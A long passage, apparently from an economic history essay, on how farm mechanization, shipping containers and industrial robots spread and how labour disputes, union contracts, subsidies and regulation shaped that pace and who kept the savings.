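Growers could switch so quickly because researchers at the University of California's Davis campus had been preparing for years. The plant breeder Jack Hanna developed a firm tomato that ripened all at once, so that a machine could take the whole crop in one pass. The engineer Coby Lorenzen designed a harvester that cut the vines and shook off the fruit, while workers riding on the machine sorted it. The tomato and the harvester wouldn't have been much use without each other. The loss of the braceros probably determined when growers bought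 the harvester. But because the braceros left at about the same time the harvester became available, we can't tell from the speed of the change how fast growers would have switched if the braceros had stayed.

In 1979 California Rural Legal Assistance, a legal aid organisation, sued the University of California on behalf of farm workers and the California Agrarian Action Project. The case rested on the Hatch Act of 1887, which gives federal money to state agricultural research stations. The plaintiffs argued that Congress had meant the money to help small farmers and rural communities, while the university's mechanization research mainly helped large growers and put farm workers out of work.

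In 1987 a county judge ordered the university to set up a procedure to ensure that it considered the people the Act was meant to serve, especially small family farmers, but he did not forbid research on machines. In 1989 the state Court of Appeal reversed the decision, finding that the Act did not require such a procedure. The suit could not have slowed the tomato harvester, which had taken over the crop eleven years before the filing. If the order had survived, it would have changed how the university chose its projects but might have left many of the choices the same.

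### Paying for the research

Public research money had also sped up cotton mechanization. In 1946 Congress doubled agricultural research funds and started a project to adapt every part of cotton growing to the picking machine. Government scientists worked on new plant varieties and on gins, the machines that separate cotton from its seeds, because machine-picked cotton was wetter and dirtier. County agents then taught farmers the best methods. Average yields rose by 74 percent between the late 1940s and the early 1960s, partly because of this work and partly because farmers used more fertilizer on their best land.

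Heinicke and Grove think that without rising yields the picker might not have been profitable in the Southeast until much later, though they could not measure how much the public research contributed. The government's own experts expected machines to pick at most 10 percent of the cotton in Arkansas in 1955, but the actual figure was 25 percent. Congress did not pass any of the proposals to retrain or relocate displaced farm workers, so the pickers bore much of the loss from a change that the public had paid to develop.

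Around the time of the California lawsuit, Bob Bergland, President Carter's Agriculture Secretary, said he would not spend federal money on research that replaced willing farm workers with machines. The effect of such a refusal depends on who else would pay for the research. International Harvester financed its own cotton picker because cotton was a huge market. A machine for a single vegetable might sell only a few thousand units, so companies had less reason to develop one and public money probably mattered more. Withholding that money in the 1940s might well have left tomato growers without a harvester when the braceros went home. Bergland acted decades later and left office in January 1981, while a harvesting machine typically took ten or twenty years to develop. States, universities and companies could also continue the research with their own money.

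## Shipping containers and the docks, from 1956 to the port automation dispute

Of the four technologies, the shipping container best shows what workers can win when they control a chokepoint. The container, a metal box that moves between truck, train and ship without anyone unpacking it, threatened most of the work dockworkers did. But dockworkers in the 1950s had much more power than cotton pickers, who could leave the fields but could not stop a grower from buying a machine. Dockworkers handled nearly everything that crossed an ocean, at both ends of the voyage, and could keep a ship from earning money by refusing to load it.

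### Loading a ship by hand

Before containers, dockers (longshoremen in the United States) loaded general cargo by a method called break-bulk. Trucks and trains brought sacks, barrels and crates to a shed on the pier, often days or weeks before the ship sailed. Dockers sorted the goods, stacked them on pallets or in slings and winched each load into the hold, where other men stowed it piece by piece so it would not shift at sea. At the destination, other dockers did this in reverse. New York dockers joked that they earned "twenty dollars a day and all the Scotch you could carry home" because theft was so common.

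A cargo ship typically spent as much time in port as at sea. The maritime historian Brian Cudahy, writing in TR News (2006), quotes a shipping executive's estimate that moving cargo the last 1,000 feet, from the street into the hold, cost his company more than carrying it across the ocean. *Estimating the Effects of the Container Revolution on World Trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2013) cites a 1964 cost breakdown for a truckload of medicine sent from Chicago to Nancy, France, in which the ports accounted for 48.7 percent of the cost and the ocean voyage for 24.4 percent.

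In 1937, Malcom McLean, a trucker from North Carolina, waited days at New York harbour while longshoremen loaded his cotton. On April 26, 1956, his converted tanker, the *Ideal X*, left Newark for Houston with 58 truck bodies on a platform above its deck. Marc Levinson's history *The Box*, as quoted in Hicks's *Innovations in transportation*, puts the cost of loading a conventional ship that year at $5.83 a ton and the *Ideal X* at 15.8 cents a ton, 97 percent less. According to FreightWaves, McLean, who was selling the service, made this calculation himself. It excludes the cost of the boxes, the ship and the rest of the journey.

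Containers greatly reduced the labour needed to move cargo. In January 1959 the first crane built for containers began lifting a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, more than forty times what a team of longshoremen averaged. After containers reached Britain and western Europe, a dock worker's output there rose from 1.7 tons an hour in 1965 to 30 in 1970–71, according to the consulting firm McKinsey.

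### Ten years before containers crossed the Atlantic

Despite these savings, containers stayed on American domestic routes until 1966, apart from a few ventures such as a service to Venezuela in 1960. Regulation was one reason. The Interstate Commerce Commission controlled the rates of American railways, truckers and coastal ships and treated them as separate industries. In 1931 it had ruled that a railway could not charge less for a mixed container than the rate for the most expensive goods inside, which removed much of the reason for using one. A trucking company also needed the commission's permission to buy a shipping line, and McLean gave up his trucking business to own ships. The commission wanted stable rates for the existing carriers, and it slowed the adoption of containers as a side effect.

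Shipping lines also used boxes of different sizes. McLean chose 35 feet, the longest that American highways allowed, while other companies preferred shorter boxes that were easier to lift and stack. Equipment built for one size did not necessarily suit another, so a port or railway that invested early could be left with the wrong kind. In 1961 the US Federal Maritime Board settled on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet and announced that the government would subsidise the building of container ships only if they were designed for those sizes. This steered the industry towards common sizes without forbidding others, and McLean's company kept its 35-foot containers for years.

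The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted the American lengths in 1964, along with a few smaller sizes that Europeans wanted, and agreed on strength and lifting fittings in 1965, according to Bernhofen and colleagues. Rua (2014), in *Diffusion of Containerization*, dates the approval of the standard to 1967, after six years of negotiation. McLean's company opened its service to Europe in April 1966, so if the standard came into force only in 1967, it can't have prompted the first crossings, though it may well have persuaded other lines and ports to follow.

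Cost was another obstacle. Shipowners, terminal operators and port agencies in the United States spent $7.5 billion on ships, containers and port facilities between 1968 and 1973. By 1977 a crane cost about $1.75 million and an acre of waterfront up to $300,000. The port authorities of New York and London were reluctant to spend heavily on something so uncertain, so some lines moved to small ports and put up their own cranes. Investments also depended on one another, because a line gained little from buying a container ship unless the port at the other end had a crane too.

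The Vietnam War solved part of this problem for the Pacific. In the late 1960s McLean persuaded the American military that sealed containers would protect supplies from thieves and the enemy. The army's cargo paid for the voyage out, and his ships collected exports from Asian ports such as Japan's on the way home. European ports were already receiving container ships in 1966, and McLean's success in Vietnam is a plausible reason the Pacific followed so soon. The publisher's description on Goodbooks' *The Box* page overstates its effect by saying that it took this success to persuade the world of the container's potential.

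Countries joined the container network quickly. Rua collected the opening dates of container ports in 145 countries and found that containers reached half of them in 20 years and nearly 90 percent by 1983. Comin and Hobijn estimate that trucks took 35 years, and freight railways 79, to reach half of the countries in their sample. A country was almost twice as likely to adopt containers if its share of trade with the United States was ten percentage points higher. Peru, Nigeria and the Philippines, which traded heavily with the early adopters, had container ports before 1971.

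Trading partners therefore set much of the pace for a country's ports. Individual exporters adopted containers more slowly, because they also had to pay the fixed cost of reorganising their shipping. Containers' share of trade rose rapidly only after half of the countries had built a container port, and the growth of container leasing in the 1970s then made containers easier to use.

### The West Coast sells its work rules

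Longshoremen on the American West Coast made their main bargain before containers mattered much to them. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had built up many work rules. Employers had to put eight men in the hold for each hatch, and a sling load could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. If cargo arrived on a pallet, longshoremen might have to unload it onto the dock and restack it on a pallet before it could go aboard.

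Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, traces the union's decision to sell these rules to 1957. Trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo from ships, and the union's leaders thought new methods were inevitable. They also feared that if they resisted, the government would impose worse terms than they could negotiate.

In October 1960 the union and the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented employers, signed the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization*. It let employers change methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring men they did not need, and it cut the minimum team in the hold to four. In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund, on top of $1.5 million they had already collected, for a total of $29 million. The fund guaranteed a minimum weekly wage if new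 methods cut a man's hours, but not if trade slumped. An illegal stoppage would cost the fund up to $13,650 a day.

According to Levinson's account, as summarised by Econlib, a longshoreman with 25 years of service received $7,920 when he retired at 65, about 70 weeks' basic pay. Others were guaranteed 35 hours' pay a week. Men hired after the agreement would never qualify for the guarantee, so the employers' obligation would shrink as the older men left.

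The negotiators did not discuss containers, which they thought were a specialised domestic technology, according to *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First* (Bridgman, 2021). They were thinking of pallets, forklifts and bigger sling loads. Employers now present the agreement as a deal about containers, and the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) wrote that it included them. The agreement did matter for containers, because it removed in advance many of the rules the union could have used against them.

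The feared loss of work did not happen during the first contract. Trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, and West Coast longshoremen worked 26.7 million hours in 1966, up from 23.8 million in 1960. About $13 million was left in the fund, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, and the union paid it out as $1,200 bonuses to about 10,000 men. The next contract dropped the weekly guarantee and raised the retirement payment to $13,000.

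Containers then arrived in large numbers. Hours worked fell from 24.3 million in 1969 to 19.7 million in 1970, and in July 1971 the union began a strike that closed the coast's ports for 134 days, interrupted by a court order that President Nixon obtained. The union wanted its members to pack all containers at any new or expanded depot run by McLean's company. It won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week, a rise in pay and benefits of 34.3 percent over seventeen months, and a tax of one dollar on each long ton of container cargo packed or unpacked within fifty miles of a port. The tax helped pay for the guarantee, which the men had given up in 1966, when work was plentiful.

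By 1977 longshoremen were handling 4.7 tons an hour, up from 0.84 in 1960, and working half as many hours in total. Keesling values the hours saved over the whole period at nearly $4.1 billion. By the same method, the savings from 1961 to 1965 were roughly $100 million, more than three times what employers paid into the first fund. This method counts every productivity gain as a result of the agreement, including any that employers would have achieved without it, so their actual profit on the deal was smaller, though it was probably still a good bargain for them.

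### The East Coast keeps the packing

In 1958 the New York branch of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represented dockers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, resolved not to handle any cargo that arrived in containers, according to the Taipei Times (2024). An arbitration award in 1960 let employers use containers in return for a royalty on each ton. From 1966, according to Bridgman, employers also guaranteed enrolled longshoremen pay for at least 1,400 hours a year, whether or not there was work.

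After a strike in 1968–69, the ILA won a claim on work that containers had moved away from the pier, which West Coast longshoremen had not yet asked for. If anyone but the cargo's owner packed a container within fifty miles of the port, ILA members had the right to unpack and repack it at the pier. The shipping line could avoid this by paying $1,000 into a union welfare fund, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *National Labor Relations Board v. ILA* (1980). These Rules on Containers gave shippers a reason to use longshoremen, but also a reason to pack containers just beyond the fifty-mile line or have their own employees do it.

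Warehouse and trucking firms within the line lost business and complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law. A union may bargain to preserve its own members' work, but it may not force an employer to boycott another company. In 1980 the board's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the rules required either duplicated work or prohibitive fines and claimed work that others had traditionally done. The Court decided that the board had defined the disputed work wrongly and sent the case back. In June 1985, in *NLRB v. Int'l Longshoremen's Assn*, the Court upheld the rules as a lawful attempt to preserve longshoremen's work.

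That victory under labour law did not save the rules, because they depended on the shipping lines to carry them out, and the lines also had to obey the Shipping Acts, which forbid them to treat customers unequally. The U.S. Department of Justice (1988) told the Supreme Court that the Federal Maritime Commission had found the prices and conditions the lines used to carry out the rules discriminatory, even though the underlying bargain was legal. The court refused to hear the union's appeal in 1989.

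It is unclear how many containers longshoremen repacked, or whether the rules slowed the use of containers at all. The share of New York's general cargo that moved in containers more than doubled between 1967 and 1970, from 14 to 31 percent, while the union was striking for the rules and then enforcing them. In 1973 New York and New Jersey handled 37 percent of the country's container tonnage. These figures also count against a claim in Air Freight News (2023) that union resistance kept East Coast ports from sharing in the benefits the West Coast enjoyed. The Pacific ports later grew faster, but they were closer to the Asian factories that supplied the growth.

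### Who got the savings

Bridgman compared New York employers' labour costs per ton with what they would have been if employers had kept the whole gain in productivity. His measure includes benefits such as pensions and guaranteed income, and adjusts for general inflation in goods prices.

| Change in real labour cost per ton, New York and New Jersey | 1966–70 | 1966–75 | 1960–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
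| If all productivity gains had cut costs | −27% | −58% | −85% |
| Wages only | −22% | −45% | −64% |
| Wages and benefits together | −11% | −14% | −31% |

Between 1966 and 1975, employers saved about a quarter of what they might have, because payments for idle or retired longshoremen used up most of the savings from a large fall in wages per ton. Bridgman concludes that the unions' deals delayed the saving in labour costs by about a decade, until the men who held the guarantees began to retire. He argues that the unions succeeded because a single union covered every major port on each coast, so a shipping line could not avoid it by using another port on the same coast.

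His comparison somewhat exaggerates what bargaining won, because it assumes that real hourly pay would otherwise have stayed the same. Pay was rising across the American economy in the late 1960s, and longshoremen would have received some of that increase even without containers. But the gap between wages and total cost is hard to explain except by bargaining, because it consists largely of benefits the unions negotiated to compensate for lost work.

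Shippers also waited for cheaper freight. The cost of transport fell from 10 percent of the value of American imports in 1965 to 6.7 percent in 1973, but most of that drop came by 1966, before containers could have caused it. Longshoremen's benefits explain part of the delay. Shipping lines also had to pay for new ships and terminals, and oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s.

Trade still grew as containers spread. Bernhofen and colleagues studied trade in several hundred products among 22 rich countries from 1962 to 1990, comparing pairs of countries before and after both had begun using containers. The change was associated with 320 percent more trade within the same five-year period and 790 percent more cumulatively over twenty years. By the same method, joining a free-trade agreement was associated with 45 percent more. Trade between two countries did not pick up before both had containers,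 which supports a causal interpretation. In a wider sample of 157 countries, trade did pick up beforehand, so the researchers make no causal claim for that sample.

The estimate is large enough to doubt. An increase of 790 percent would multiply trade almost nine times, while world trade grew about seven and a half times between the early 1960s and 1990. The figure comes from comparing pairs of countries that had containers with pairs that did not yet, and nearly all of the 22 countries adopted them within a few years of each other, which leaves few pairs to compare. Governments were also cutting tariffs between 1967 and 1972, mostly on the manufactured goods that fit in containers, and Bridgman attributes the early growth in trade to those cuts. Both accounts could be partly right, because containers made shipping faster and safer before they made it cheaper. They cut the journey between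 Europe and Australia from 70 days to 34, and the cost of insuring the cargo from 24 pence a ton to 4.

### The ban at Tilbury

From early 1968, Britain's Transport and General Workers' Union refused to handle most container traffic at Tilbury, where the Port of London Authority had built a modern container terminal down the Thames from the old docks. The union kept up the ban while it bargained over pay and jobs, and the terminal stood largely idle for about two years.

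When the union kept containers out of Tilbury, shipping lines could use other ports. Felixstowe, a small private port in Suffolk, had opened a container berth in 1967 and took container cargo while Tilbury could not. It stood outside the National Dock Labour Scheme, which protected dockers' jobs in London and Liverpool. Shipping lines could also unload at Rotterdam or Antwerp and send the containers across the North Sea on smaller ships. As London and Liverpool declined, Felixstowe gained 40 percent of Britain's container traffic, according to Postrel's *The Container That Changed the World*.

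The ban does not appear to have delayed container adoption in Britain as a whole. Containers carried about 20 percent of suitable British trade in 1967 and about 80 percent in 1973. The same rise also took six years in Japan, which started three years later and had no such ban. A logistic curve through the two British figures, with a ceiling of 100 percent, rises from 10 to 90 percent in about nine and a half years. The ban fell in the middle of that period. One terminal lost about two years of business and the containers landed elsewhere, which makes the ban as clear a case of leakage as any in this history.

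Tilbury recovered after the two-year ban. By 1972 ships carrying containers from Europe to Australia loaded at just three ports, Hamburg, Rotterdam and Tilbury. In 1965 ships on that route had called at any of eleven. This makes it harder to blame the ban for London's long decline. Old city docks lacked the open land that containers needed, and San Francisco lost its trade to Oakland even though the same union worked both ports. *The Local Impact of Containerization* (Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua, 2018) found that deep harbours were cheaper to convert, and that counties near container ports grew by an additional 70 percent from 1950 to 2010.

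Job guarantees probably did more than the ban to move trade away from the old British ports. *Off the waterfront* (El-Sahli and Upward, 2015) describes how the rules protected dockers from redundancy for almost twenty years while port activity moved to entirely new places. Employers opening a terminal had good reason to choose a port where they could hire and dismiss workers freely.

The job guarantees worked well for the dockers themselves. *Off the Waterfront* (El-Sahli and Upward, 2017) followed British dock workers through forty years of census records and matched them with men in similar unskilled jobs. The guarantees protected the dockers' employment until the government abolished the scheme in 1989, and afterwards former dockers did no worse than the comparison group. That is a modest standard, because unskilled men in Britain generally did very badly from the 1970s on. The guarantees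 let dockers grow older in secure jobs and spread the job losses over two decades, whereas factory workers often lost their jobs all at once.

### From containers to driverless cranes

American dockers kept their share of the savings from containers, paid as royalties, after the first generation retired. Capital & Main's *New Longshore Contract* reported that at the end of 2012, more than half a century after the first royalty, royalties were still the main obstacle to a new contract for nearly 15,000 longshoremen on the East and Gulf coasts. The union kept the royalties and called off a strike.

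By then the new threat was terminal automation, with cranes and vehicles that move containers without a driver on board. The two unions had again agreed to different terms. West Coast contracts since 2008 have allowed employers to automate. When a terminal at Pier 400 in Los Angeles planned to introduce driverless vehicles in 2019, the dispute was therefore over the port's permit for the project, and the terminal went ahead after agreeing to retrain some workers. Automation was still one of the issues that delayed the West Coast contract in 2023.

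The ILA would not accept the same terms. On October 1, 2024, 45,000 of its members began a three-day strike at ports from Maine to Texas. Employers offered a 62 percent pay rise over six years, and both sides left automation for further talks. They reached an agreement on automation in January 2025, a few days before the extended contract ran out, and members ratified the new contract in February. It runs until September 2030.

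The contract bars fully automated equipment. Employers may bring in new machines that still need people, including partly automated cranes, but they must add union jobs alongside some of them. Approximate Mind, an anonymous website that describes these terms, says fewer than 1,500 port employees in Rotterdam move over 13 million containers a year, while more than 3,700 ILA members in New York and New Jersey handle about 9 million. The headcounts may not cover the same jobs, so the true gap could be smaller.

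This contract is the closest any dock union has come to controlling the technology as well as the proceeds from it. It is too early to say how much it will slow automation, since few East Coast terminals had planned to go fully driverless, and employers might have found the machines too expensive even without a ban. The contract also allows partial automation, so for many employers it may mainly change how many people they must hire with each machine, which would steer automation rather than delay it.

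The union can hold such a line because shippers who want to avoid it must send their cargo through Canada, Mexico or the West Coast, which is expensive for goods bound for New York or Atlanta. Factory unions seldom have that advantage, because their employers can often build a plant somewhere else. During containerization, the ILA used its power over East Coast ports for its own members. *Inside the Box* (Horning 2026), a dissertation on the union in that period, finds that it was unable or unwilling to use that power for wider solidarity with other workers.

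Dockers won money most reliably, and they won the most in the years when containers spread fastest. They also won time for the men already on the docks, but this meant that later recruits on the West Coast would never have the same protection and that new work in Britain went to other ports. They had little control over the use of containers. The ban at Tilbury failed because containers could go through another port down the coast, and the Rules on Containers fell because the employers who carried them out answered to a second regulator. The 2025 contract faces neither problem yet, and employers can reopen the question of automation in 2030.

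## Industrial robots, 1961 to 2026

An industrial robot is a mechanical arm that its owner can program to weld, paint, lift or assemble, and reprogram for another job. Car makers bought most of the early ones. Unlike the dock unions, the car workers controlled no chokepoint.

### Unimate and the slow American start

In 1954 the American inventor George Devol applied for a patent on a machine that could store a series of movements and repeat them. He and the engineer Joseph Engelberger developed it into the Unimate, and in 1961 General Motors put the first one to work in a die-casting plant near Trenton, New Jersey. It lifted hot metal parts out of the casting machine, a job that was unpleasant and dangerous. General Motors reportedly paid $18,000 for a machine that had cost about $65,000 to build. Engelberger's company, Unimation, made no profit until 1975.

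Spot welding was the first large market for robots, because each car body needs thousands of welds in the same places and the welding gun is heavy. Around 1970 General Motors rebuilt its plant at Lordstown, Ohio, with Unimate robots on the welding line. Most other American manufacturers saw little reason to follow. Factories that made one product in huge numbers could use cheaper specialized machinery, and those with varied products could use people. The early robots also had no vision or touch sensors, so every part had to reach them in the same position, and the equipment that held and fed the parts could cost more than the robot.

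Kawasaki Heavy Industries bought a licence from Unimation in 1968 and soon built its own version in Japan. Around 1981 the Robot Institute of America counted about 14,000 robots in Japan and 4,100 in the United States, using a stricter definition of a robot than Japanese industry did. Estimates from the 1980s put other industrial countries 4.4 to 7.8 years behind Japan, with adoption curves of much the same shape. Japanese electronics firms also used many robots for assembly, while elsewhere robots mostly welded cars.

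### Why Japan moved first

Edwin Mansfield, whose study of twelve industrial processes showed how slowly major firms copied one another, had a model that could be applied to this gap. In the model, every firm that adopts a technology makes the remaining ones more likely to adopt it, which produces the logistic curve. For his twelve processes, he estimated the steepness of that curve as

$$b = z + 0.53\,\pi - 0.027\,S$$

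Here *z* is a constant for each industry, and *S* is the cost of the innovation as a percentage of a typical firm's assets. Profitability, *π*, is the longest payback period that firms will accept divided by the innovation's payback period.

Because *π* depends on what firms will accept, two countries can adopt the same machine at very different speeds. Suppose a robot pays for itself in three years. Firms in one country require payback within three years, so *π* is 1, and firms in the other will wait six, so *π* is 2. If *b* is 0.3 in the first country, it is 0.83 in the second, and the 10–90 lag is about fifteen years in the first and five in the second. The numbers are invented, and Mansfield's coefficients come from coal, steel, brewing and railways, but the example shows how much adopters' patience can matter. Many observers in the 1980s believed that Japanese managers accepted slower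 paybacks than American ones.

Mansfield's *Robots and the Imitation Process* (1990) used the model to analyse the spread of robots in Japan and the United States. His broader comparison, *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, found that Japanese firms introduced new products and processes faster and more cheaply, but only when the technology came from outside the firm. Japanese firms also spent relatively more on tooling and manufacturing facilities, while American firms spent more on launching products. In robotics, Japan's advantage was greater at stages closer to the market. This is consistent with the history of the industrial robot, which Americans invented and a Japanese company licensed.

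Japanese employers also had a labour shortage in the 1960s and brought in few foreign workers. The largest firms offered their core employees long-term jobs, so a welder who lost his task to a robot could usually expect other work at the same company.

The best-known Japanese policy can't explain Japan's lead, because Japan was already well ahead when it began. In 1980 robot makers and insurers set up the Japan Robot Leasing Company, which used low-interest loans from the state-owned Japan Development Bank to rent robots to small manufacturers. Small firms lagged behind large ones, and the scheme may have helped them catch up.

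### General Motors in the 1980s

General Motors tried to catch up by spending tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment under Roger Smith, its chairman from 1981 to 1990. In 1982 it formed a robot-making venture with the Japanese firm Fanuc. The company's showpiece, the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. Reporters described robots there that painted each other instead of the cars.

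In 1984, General Motors and Toyota reopened a closed General Motors plant in Fremont, California, under Toyota's management, with many of its former workers and fairly ordinary machinery. Womack, Jones and Roos calculated in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990) that this plant needed 19 hours to assemble a car, compared with 31 at a conventional General Motors plant in Massachusetts. In their survey of car plants around the world, automation explained only about a third of the differences in productivity.

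Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School found a similar gap in *Postindustrial Manufacturing* (1986), which compared 35 American and 60 Japanese flexible manufacturing systems, groups of computer-controlled machine tools that can switch between products. The American systems made 10 kinds of part on average, and the Japanese systems made 93. American firms were using flexible machines like the old inflexible ones, much as factories had first used electric motors to turn line shafts. General Motors installed the new equipment first and meant to reorganise afterwards, so a count of its robots greatly overstated how far its factories had changed.

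The United Auto Workers did little to stop this. Since the late 1940s its contracts with General Motors had endorsed technical progress in return for regular pay rises. In 1984 it won a stronger guarantee, which barred the company from laying off workers because of new technology, outsourcing or higher productivity. Workers displaced for these reasons went into a "jobs bank" on full pay, at a cost to the company of up to $1 billion over six years. The guarantee did not cover layoffs caused by falling sales, which were the greater danger.

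In principle, a guarantee like this slows automation. If a worker costs 100 a year and a robot 60, an employer who must keep paying the worker gains nothing until she retires or fills a vacancy elsewhere. But General Motors signed the agreement in the middle of its robot programme and continued to install robots. It cut its orders after 1985, when the robots had disappointed and it was losing sales to competitors, and the American robot industry slumped. One buyer had driven both the industry's growth and its decline. The jobs bank survived until the federal rescue of the car industry in 2009.

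### Ageing and the demand for robots

A robot saves more where labour is expensive, but wages alone leave much of the difference in robot use between countries unexplained. *Robots and International Economic Development* (2021), from the Washington think tank ITIF, compared each country's robots with the number its wages would predict. South Korea had 2.4 times as many as predicted, while Canada had 44 percent fewer and Britain 73 percent fewer.

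Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, proposed that countries automate when they run short of middle-aged workers, who do most manual production work. They measured ageing as the change in the ratio of workers aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. According to MIT News, ageing alone accounts for 35 percent of the variation in robot adoption among countries. A ten-percentage-point rise in the ratio was associated with about 0.9 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of about three since the early 1990s.

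Ageing and robot adoption might occur together without ageing causing adoption, for instance if prosperous industrial regions attracted or kept workers of a certain age. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984. Those births determined the number of middle-aged workers decades later, and robots could not have influenced them. The method still assumes that past birth rates affected robot adoption only through the age of the workforce. South Korea and Germany had low birth rates, but they also built large car industries, which might help explain their use of robots.

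Two further results weaken that objection. The effect was concentrated in industries that relied on middle-aged workers and had tasks robots could do, and within the United States, areas that aged faster had more robot-related activity. As with the farm labour shortages that followed the 1927 flood, employers automated when the workers they were used to became scarce. Still, the 35 percent figure measures how well ageing predicts adoption, and other causes that correlate with ageing may account for some of it.

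### Where the robots are now

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes the standard count of industrial robots. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, and the total in use has more than doubled in seven years. The table shows those installations alongside IFR's latest figures for robot density (robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers), which Interempresas, a Spanish trade publisher, reported in November.

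| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 193 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | 469 |
| World | over 600,000 | 152 |

China installed 59 percent of the world's new robots but ranks only 19th in robot density, because it has so many factory workers. The density figures are also less reliable than they look. IFR ranked China third in 2024, then 22nd a year later after using updated Chinese labour statistics. South Korea's figure fell from 1,220 for 2024 to 1,066 for 2025. Its factories are unlikely to have scrapped an eighth of their robots in a year, so this drop probably also reflects a change in counting.

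### China's targets and subsidies

China's government made robots a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015 and followed it with a plan for the robot industry in 2016. Local governments, notably in the southern manufacturing province of Guangdong, paid firms part of the cost of machines that replaced workers. IFR's president, quoted by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026), attributes the country's success in modernising its industry to this national strategy.

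IFR benefits when governments promote robots, and the timing doesn't fully support its president's claim. China became the world's largest robot market in 2013, before either plan, as its wages rose quickly and its working-age population stopped growing. IFR itself expects labour shortages to keep demand growing until 2029. Subsidies probably brought some purchases forward, but many firms that received them would have bought robots anyway.

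It is unclear whether China even met its main target of 150 robots per 10,000 workers by 2020. IFR reported at the time that China had reached 246. But IFR now puts the density at 193 in 2025, up 147 percent from 2020, which implies that the 2020 density was only about 78, just over half the target.

The state had a clearer effect on who made the robots, which is closer to steering than to setting the pace. Chinese manufacturers have supplied more than half of the robots installed in China since 2024, and supplied 55 percent in 2025. Official planners had hoped for 70 percent by 2025, but foreign suppliers' sales grew 27 percent that year while domestic suppliers' sales grew 15 percent. Chinese companies that use robots have also begun to install them abroad. The Brazilian car industry installed almost 2,100 robots in 2025, three times as many as the year before, and the IFR thinks investment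 by Chinese car makers was the most likely reason.

### South Korea's "robot tax"

The South Korean policy usually cited as a robot tax was a cut to an existing subsidy. Companies could deduct part of their spending on productivity-raising equipment, including automation, from their tax bills. From 2018 the government of President Moon Jae-in cut the rate from 3 to 1 percent for large firms and from 5 to 3 percent for medium-sized ones, and left it at 7 percent for small firms.

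For a large firm buying a robot for 100 million won, the credit fell from 3 million won to 1 million, so the robot's net price rose about 2 percent, from 97 million to 99 million. Robot installations fell from about 38,000 in 2018 to about 28,000 in 2019, and have stayed near 31,000 a year since. If the tax change had caused the 2019 drop of roughly a quarter, each 1 percent rise in price would have reduced purchases by about 12 percent, which is hard to believe. Installations had also been declining since 2016, and they fell only slightly in 2018, the first year of the lower credit.

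Comparing medium-sized firms with slightly smaller ones that kept the full credit could measure the effect properly. Without that comparison, the best guess is that the effect was small. South Korea has had the highest robot density in the world since 2010, and it kept that position after the change. The episode provides little evidence about what a heavy tax on robots would do.

### Do worker representatives slow robots?

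In economic theory, employers with strong unions have a reason to invest less. A robot is hard to resell once engineers have built it into a production line. A union can then threaten to strike for a share of the return, and an employer who expects this may not buy the robot. Barry Hirsch found in *Labor Unions and the Economic Performance of Firms* (1991) that unionised American companies invested about 13 percent less in physical capital than similar companies without unions, including the effect of their lower profits.

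Most European evidence on robots suggests the opposite. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) found that workplaces with employee representation, such as a works council, were more likely to use robots and data-analysis software, based on a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 countries. But larger and better-organised workplaces tend to have representation more often, and controls for size and industry may not capture all such differences.

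A German reform provides a better test of whether workers' power discourages investment. Until 1994, workers held a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of even small stock corporations. Companies founded after August 10 of that year no longer had to give workers seats if they had fewer than 500 employees, but older ones still did. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies founded shortly before and after that date. Those with workers on the board built up more capital, in total and per worker. The study covers all equipment and buildings, so it doesn't show that they bought more robots.

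The reason may be that robots in Germany seldom put existing employees out of work. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and Woessner, 2021) followed German workers and regions from 1994 to 2014. Each robot removed about two manufacturing jobs, but growth in service jobs offset the loss. Exposed workers usually stayed with their employer, often in a different task, while young people lost out because manufacturers no longer hired them. Representatives elected by the current workforce can accept robots on those terms, as West Coast dockers accepted new methods in a contract that protected only the men already there.

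By contrast, Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) found that German workplaces with works councils had less digital technology on average than those without, although councils were associated with more of it where many employees did physically demanding work. This suggests that representatives favour technology that spares workers heavy labour and are warier of other kinds.

Giacomo Presidente's *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation* (2023) offers a less benign explanation for the positive results. Countries with more labour-friendly institutions had more robots, especially in industries where investments are hard to recover. Presidente infers that employers buy robots partly to escape workers' bargaining power. If so, a strong union that resists automation could end up speeding it up. The evidence can't yet distinguish this explanation from the idea that worker representation makes change easier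 to agree on, and both may be true in different workplaces.

### Hyundai's union and the humanoid robot

The hardest recent bargaining over robots took place in South Korea. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor showed a production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and said it would start using the robots at its plant in Georgia from 2028. Hyundai's Korean union said no robot would enter the workplace without a labour-management agreement. By June the union was ready to use the threat of a strike to win job protections, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026).

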